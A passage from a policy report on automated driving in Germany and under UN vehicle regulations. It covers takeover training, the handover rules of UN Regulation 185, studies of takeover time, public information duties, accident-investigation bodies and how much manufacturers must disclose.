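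The division of labour at the UN probably contributed. WP.29 writes rules for vehicles, while WP.1 deals with road traffic and drivers. The drafting group's secretary suggested that WP.1 might consider drivers' duties to use the systems correctly, or a ban on gadgets that defeat safety features, such as weights that imitate a hand on the steering wheel. Training doesn't fall clearly within either forum's work. In January 2026 a working party under WP.29 discussed updating the framework document's programme of work, but consumer education does not appear in the reports of that session or the next one, in May.

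UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, addresses users through vehicle design. Guidance proposals from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, indicate what its user provisions mean in practice. While control passes to the user, the vehicle must continuously give them enough information to take over, for example through ambient lighting, warning symbols or a change of colour on the dashboard.

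The system also checks where the user is looking. The guidance divides the relevant area into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the user may need to have looked at only one of these or at several. This check can establish that users have their eyes on the road, but not that they understand why they need to take over.

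Manufacturers also have to test with representative people. The European Commission proposed explaining "representative" as a range of users with the behaviour, skills and characteristics one can reasonably expect, "with testing not limited to engineers", in the summary's words. It encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of participants with calculations. Including people other than engineers matters a great deal for rule 20, because an engineer who helped to build the system knows the answers to all six questions above. A test with untrained owners shows whether the design works without lessons. Such tests would be more useful if manufacturers had to publish how many of those owners failed.

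In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed stricter rules, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. A user would count as "suitably engaged" only if physically able to reach the controls, looking at the relevant areas and, importantly, having already responded appropriately to the transfer of control. The vehicle would:

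- step up its warnings if the user did not re-engage as expected
- suspend permitted distractions that it provides, such as films, when the handover starts
- reduce its own steering and braking gradually, and increase them again if the car became unsafe
- fall back to a mitigated risk condition if the user was still not engaged when time ran out, and explain why the handover had ended

Under this proposal, the car would in effect test its user at every handover. It would also give immediate feedback, which a theory test taken years earlier cannot do. According to a British paper for the same meeting, the existing text of Regulation 185 contains requirements with no specific provision for assessing them.

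### Does practice improve takeovers?

Experiments suggest that introducing drivers to takeover requests helps, at least at first. In a driving-simulator study published in 2017 in the journal Human Factors, Sebastian Hergeth, Lutz Lorenz and Josef Krems compared 110 participants in four groups. One group received no introduction to takeover requests, the second read a description, the third experienced a request, and the fourth did both. Familiarisation helped more in the first takeover afterwards than in the second. A likely explanation is that the first real request teaches an unprepared driver much of what the introduction would have taught, but on a motorway that first request may also be the dangerous one.

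William Payre, Julien Cestac and Patricia Delhomme reported a different benefit in the same journal in 2016. They gave 69 licensed drivers either simple or more elaborate practice with an automated car in a simulator. Drivers who trusted the system more took longer to react in an emergency after simple practice, but the researchers found no such link after elaborate practice. This suggests that elaborate practice can keep people from relying too heavily on a system, even if it does not make everyone react faster.

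In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues analysed 129 studies of takeover time. The average was a little under three seconds, and people who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment tended to respond faster. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, however, the slowest of 26 drivers took almost 26 seconds to take back control when asked. The drivers were under no time pressure, but the variation still suggests that a ten-second handover, or a course, should not be designed for the average person.

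These results only partly support rule 20. They all rely heavily on simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody. The two training experiments tested people soon after they had practised, so they don't show whether the training still helps years later. Speed is also an incomplete measure, since a driver can take the wheel within two seconds and then steer into an occupied lane. To find out whether driving schools had done what rule 20 requires, researchers would need to retest ordinary drivers months later and compare them with untrained drivers on both the speed and the quality of their takeovers.

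### Could better design replace training?

Critics of training could cite rule 17 to argue that a car that needs a trained user is badly designed, and that a training requirement lets the manufacturer shift the blame. The objection also has practical force, because design reaches everyone who sits in the driver's seat, including the person licensed in 1990 and the tourist in a hire car. Lessons go out of date, while a manufacturer can update a confusing warning in thousands of cars.

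The objection is right about confusing controls, but a warning can help only with a problem the system has detected. Drivers also have to know, before they start reading, that they may not fall asleep. And the experiment by Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems suggests that preparation helps most at the first takeover request, before drivers can learn from repeated ones.

An introduction inside the car would combine the two approaches. Before a new user could turn on the automated function, the car could show its transition demand, let the user practise a handover in easy conditions and test whether they know what happens if nobody responds. This would cover the particular model and reach existing drivers and buyers of used cars, whom driving schools miss. It would need outside checks, because a manufacturer that wants customers to enjoy an expensive feature has little reason to set a test that some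 of them fail.

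## Informing the public about automated driving

Lessons and in-car introductions reach people who drive. A pedestrian or a passenger on a driverless bus needs no licence and depends on public information, which is the subject of rule 12. The rule contains three duties that one can check separately:

- Information: the public learns about the technology and its use in enough detail to tell different systems apart, including what they cannot do.
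- Guidance: somebody turns the commission's principles into guidance on where vehicles may operate and how to program them, and publishes it in an understandable form.
- Review: a competent independent body examines that guidance.

A campaign to win acceptance could meet only the duty to inform, and only if it included unwelcome facts. It would not produce guidance on programming or a body to review it. The campaign could even win acceptance by misinforming people, since someone who wrongly believes that a Level 2 car drives itself may be very willing to buy one.

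### Plain names and public dialogue

In its 2017 action plan, the German federal government promised to make automated driving accessible and understandable to all road users, let them experience it, and publish transparent guidelines for its use.

The most useful result so far is probably a set of three names from the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). They address a problem that Shi explained in the BASt paper *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*. Research and fatal accidents both cast doubt on whether users of assistance systems understand the intended use of these systems as the manufacturers do.

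The names describe the role of the person in the car, who drives in assisted mode, must be ready to take over in automated mode and is a passenger in autonomous mode. They improve on *hochautomatisiert* and *vollautomatisiert*, which confused even the translators of the commission's report.

The terms for levels of automation are still not used consistently. Bundesregierung's *Die Zukunft fährt autonom* (2024), the federal strategy for autonomous driving, puts Level 4 under "autonomous". DVR's *Psychologische Anforderungen an die Nutzung automatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (2022), a resolution of the German Road Safety Council, groups it with Level 3 under "automated". Car buyers are unlikely to be more consistent than specialists. The *Lexikon*, a plain-language German glossary, still lists the older terms, though it explains clearly that drivers switch automated functions on themselves and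 can override them at any time.

The strategy covers public information in a chapter called "Promoting willingness to use". It plans a dialogue to present the technology's opportunities and show that the government handles any risks responsibly. Some of its plans go further than advertising. It intends to include surveys and publications in research projects and to use citizens' views in planning, and the government wants transparency about the technology's limits as well as its opportunities. But it presents even the collection of accident data partly as a way to keep people willing to use the vehicles after a crash, although an honest accident report may give them a good reason to stop.

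In 2026 members of parliament asked what the government had done to raise acceptance of automated driving, what it planned to do and how it measured the effect. The government replied on 29 June, in *Forschungs-, Technologie- und Transferstand beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2026), that research projects were studying acceptance but had no results yet. It named no measures or indicators. Almost nine years after the action plan, it offered no evidence that the public was better informed, though the members had asked only about acceptance, not knowledge.

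In a 2026 paper, parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, came closer to what rule 12 describes. It explained the automation levels and the law, gave registration figures and set out criticisms of the rules, but few people outside parliament are likely to read the paper.

### What surveys show

Without government results, the available figures come mostly from Bitkom, the association of the German digital industry, which has an interest in the answers. Bitkom commissioned a representative survey of 1,004 people aged 16 and over for *Die Hälfte der Deutschen sagt dem autonomen Fahren eine große Zukunft voraus* (2025). Of the respondents, 99% were willing to use "one or another" autonomous means of transport. The wording explains much of this high figure, because the survey covered transport by road, water and air, and a person who would board an autonomous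 ferry but never a driverless car presumably counts as willing. Only 26% would board an autonomous aircraft.

In a newer Bitkom survey, 69% expected autonomous driving to become standard, according to the association's release, *Deutsche trauen Autoindustrie eine Rückkehr zu alter Stärke zu* (2026). In *Deutsche trauen Autoindustrie ein Comeback zu, aber nur mit Innovationen*, Hesse (2026) puts the sample at 1,003 people.

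Neither figure measures knowledge, since people can expect robotaxis everywhere and still not know whether they may sleep in a Level 3 car. In Bitkom's *Schneller ans Ziel, weniger Fahrspaß* (2025), legal uncertainty was the drawback respondents named most often. This would suggest that public information has failed if respondents had not heard that Germany has had laws on automated driving since 2017, but that it has worked if they knew the laws and found them unclear.

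A survey to test whether the duty to inform has been met would need questions with correct answers. Researchers could ask who is driving in assisted mode, or what a driverless vehicle does when it loses its radio link, and repeat the questions every few years. They should include pedestrians and cyclists, who are the least likely to see information written for buyers.

### Guidance without an independent reviewer

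Some official guidance exists. The Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. This puts two of the commission's best-known principles into law. The 2024 strategy also mentions a guide, available since that year, with criteria for approving areas where driverless vehicles may operate.

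Both are useful to lawyers and assessors, but a cyclist cannot learn from them how much room a vehicle will leave when overtaking, nor can a parent learn how it behaves near a school. This behaviour would be the hard part to explain in the guidance that rule 12 calls for, because it may differ between manufacturers and change with a software update.

Germany has not created an independent body to review such guidance, and none of the measures in the 2024 strategy would create one. The closest group is the Round Table on Autonomous Driving, which the government describes as an independent adviser to the transport ministry. Its members come from business, research and civil society, and it is supposed to follow and evaluate the strategy. It advises on how to spread the technology, which is quite different from checking how companies program it, and those companies are among its members.

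Public demand for an ethics body may be weak. In an earlier survey of 1,006 people, Bitkom asked who should settle ethical questions about autonomous vehicles. Research institutions came first with 34%, followed by manufacturers with 25% and lawmakers with 24%. Only 11% chose an ethics council or similar independent body. The survey is limited evidence against rule 12, because the rule's "professionally suitable independent body" could be a research institution, and reviewing guidance is a smaller job than settling ethical questions.

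In Rule 8, the commission thought it desirable for an independent public agency, such as a federal bureau for accidents involving automated vehicles, to process the lessons from accidents systematically. In the reactions collected by Science Media Center, Winner, otherwise a critic of the rules, agreed that such an agency was necessary. In its discussion in the BMVI report, the commission also proposed that manufacturers send errors they had found to a catalogue of dangerous situations at an independent public institution, so that others could learn from them.

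The 2017 action plan promised to give this catalogue to a neutral body "yet to be determined". Seven years later, the strategy still described the accident body as "to be set up" and assigned the work to BASt and the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). The scenario database was due by the end of 2026, under a committee at the KBA.

A proposed amendment to the Road Traffic Act would have BASt investigate accidents. The car industry's association, the Verband der Automobilindustrie, responded in *StVG-Novelle* (2025), an entry in parliament's lobby register. It asked lawmakers to limit the investigations to accidents with injuries or serious damage. It also wanted BASt to keep control of the investigations, delegate no work to third parties, and use data the KBA already receives. The limit would save money but exclude near misses and probably badly placed stops in which nobody is hurt.

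BASt has the expertise for this work but belongs to the transport ministry, which wants Germany to lead in autonomous driving. The KBA approves the vehicles, so it would be examining the results of its own decisions. Germany's air accident bureau is also under the ministry, but the law protects the independence of its investigations and it publishes its reports. BASt could do what rule 8 proposed, instead of a separate agency, but only with similar guarantees.

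### What a Berlin resident can find out

In spring 2026, regular driverless services were about to begin in Germany, according to slides by Hauslbauer (2026) of the German Aerospace Center. In June, a Berlin senator attended a test of an autonomous vehicle, which the headline of Autohaus' *TÜV prüft autonom fahrendes Fahrzeug* described as almost ready for the road. If an operator now starts a driverless taxi service in Berlin, a resident might want to know where the vehicles are approved to drive, how they behave in an emergency and what incidents they have been involved in.

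The approved area is the easiest detail to find, at least roughly, because a taxi service has to tell customers where it runs and its app will normally show a map. However, the map may cover less than the approved area, and it is unlikely to explain the conditions of the approval, such as limits on speed or weather, which are in the authority's files.

The resident can look up the general rule on safe stopping in an emergency in the Road Traffic Act. To find out whether this model can reach the side of the road with a broken sensor, the resident would need the manufacturer's risk assessment and operating manual. The Act requires both documents but gives residents no right to see them.

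Incidents are the hardest subject to inform the public about. The owner of a driverless vehicle must store data about accidents, near misses and interventions by the technical supervisor, and give them to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) on request. The KBA may share non-personal data with universities and certain public bodies for research. Somebody injured by the vehicle can demand the data needed for a legal claim, but a resident who only saw it stop on a tram line cannot.

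General accident statistics help little, because the published totals can show whether Berlin's roads are becoming safer but not how one company's vehicles behave. According to the German car club ACE (2026), the police send records to the Federal Statistical Office, which passes data to BASt, and BASt supplies the insurers' accident researchers.

The resident can also file a freedom-of-information request. Federal law, which covers the KBA, protects a company's trade secrets unless the company agrees to release them. Berlin's law, by contrast, allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the company's. The resident may therefore get more from the city than from the KBA, but must first name the right document and wait for a decision.

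Damm (2026), speaking for the KBA at a parliamentary hearing, welcomed a proposal to let citizens look up a vehicle's technical data by its identification number. This could help someone buying a used car, but a neighbour could not use it to find out how a robotaxi had behaved.

### What manufacturers must disclose under UN rules

UN rules on information are strongest for people who use or buy a car. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver stays responsible. Its drafters warned that the more smoothly such a system works, the more easily drivers come to trust it with things it cannot do.

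Manufacturers must provide clear information, free of charge and in addition to the manual, about what the system does, its limits and the driver's role. They may not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities. These requirements come close to the commission's rule 12, which calls for information in a "sufficiently differentiated manner", and are easier to enforce because an authority can compare a brochure with the approved system. They do not help pedestrians, who will not look up information about an approaching car.

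Manufacturers mostly share safety evidence only with the authorities. Under Regulation 157, on Level 3 lane keeping, the manufacturer gives the approval authority a formal set of documents and keeps further confidential material on its own premises, open to inspection. Under Regulation 185, manufacturers also report safety problems after sale to the authorities. They do not have to publish these reports, so whether the public sees anything depends on national law and on what an authority chooses to release.

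Autohaus summed up the new standard as "at least as safe as a human" in the headline of *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*. Without published data on accidents and distances driven, nobody outside the authorities and companies can check whether vehicles on the road meet it.

### How much should stay secret?

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep some of this information confidential. Test scenarios and sensor settings are expensive to develop, and rivals could copy them. A public list of situations that confuse a vehicle would help anybody who wanted to stop or crash it. Raw incident counts can also mislead, since a company with a thousand vehicles will probably report more incidents than one with ten, even if its vehicles are safer. Companies may also be less candid in their reports if they expect every one to become a headline.

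German industry groups talk more about costs in their public demands. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that authorities approving an operating area should check only whether the roads are suitable, and not reassess vehicles the KBA has already assessed. It also calls a compulsory full inspection every 90 days disproportionate, because the vehicles constantly monitor themselves. Avoiding duplicate checks is sensible, but the local authority, which residents are most likely to ask, would then know less about the vehicles on its streets.

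The DVR, a road-safety group, called for an independent commission of psychologists on the use of automated functions. At EU level, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues made recommendations on explainability as well as safety and privacy in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed that report in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020) but wanted a stronger stance.

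Manufacturers currently keep more information secret than the arguments for secrecy justify. Publishing the distance driven alongside the number of incidents makes the counts less misleading, and an authority can withhold information about a dangerous weakness until the manufacturer has fixed it. In 2021 the American agency NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. It published the data but let companies ask it to keep some details confidential. Waymo also publishes figures on its mileage and safety, although companies that choose which figures to publish can pick flattering ones. When members of parliament asked the German government what it concluded from Waymo's data, it named no specific conclusion. It replied that it follows international developments and takes them into account when designing suitable conditions for the technology.

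For each incident, an authority could publish the date, the place, any injuries, what the vehicle did and what the investigation found, without revealing any source code. Answering some questions, such as whether a manufacturer tested enough emergency stops, would still require confidential files. The independent body in rule 12 would be most useful for these questions, because it could read the files and publish its conclusions without giving the files to competitors.
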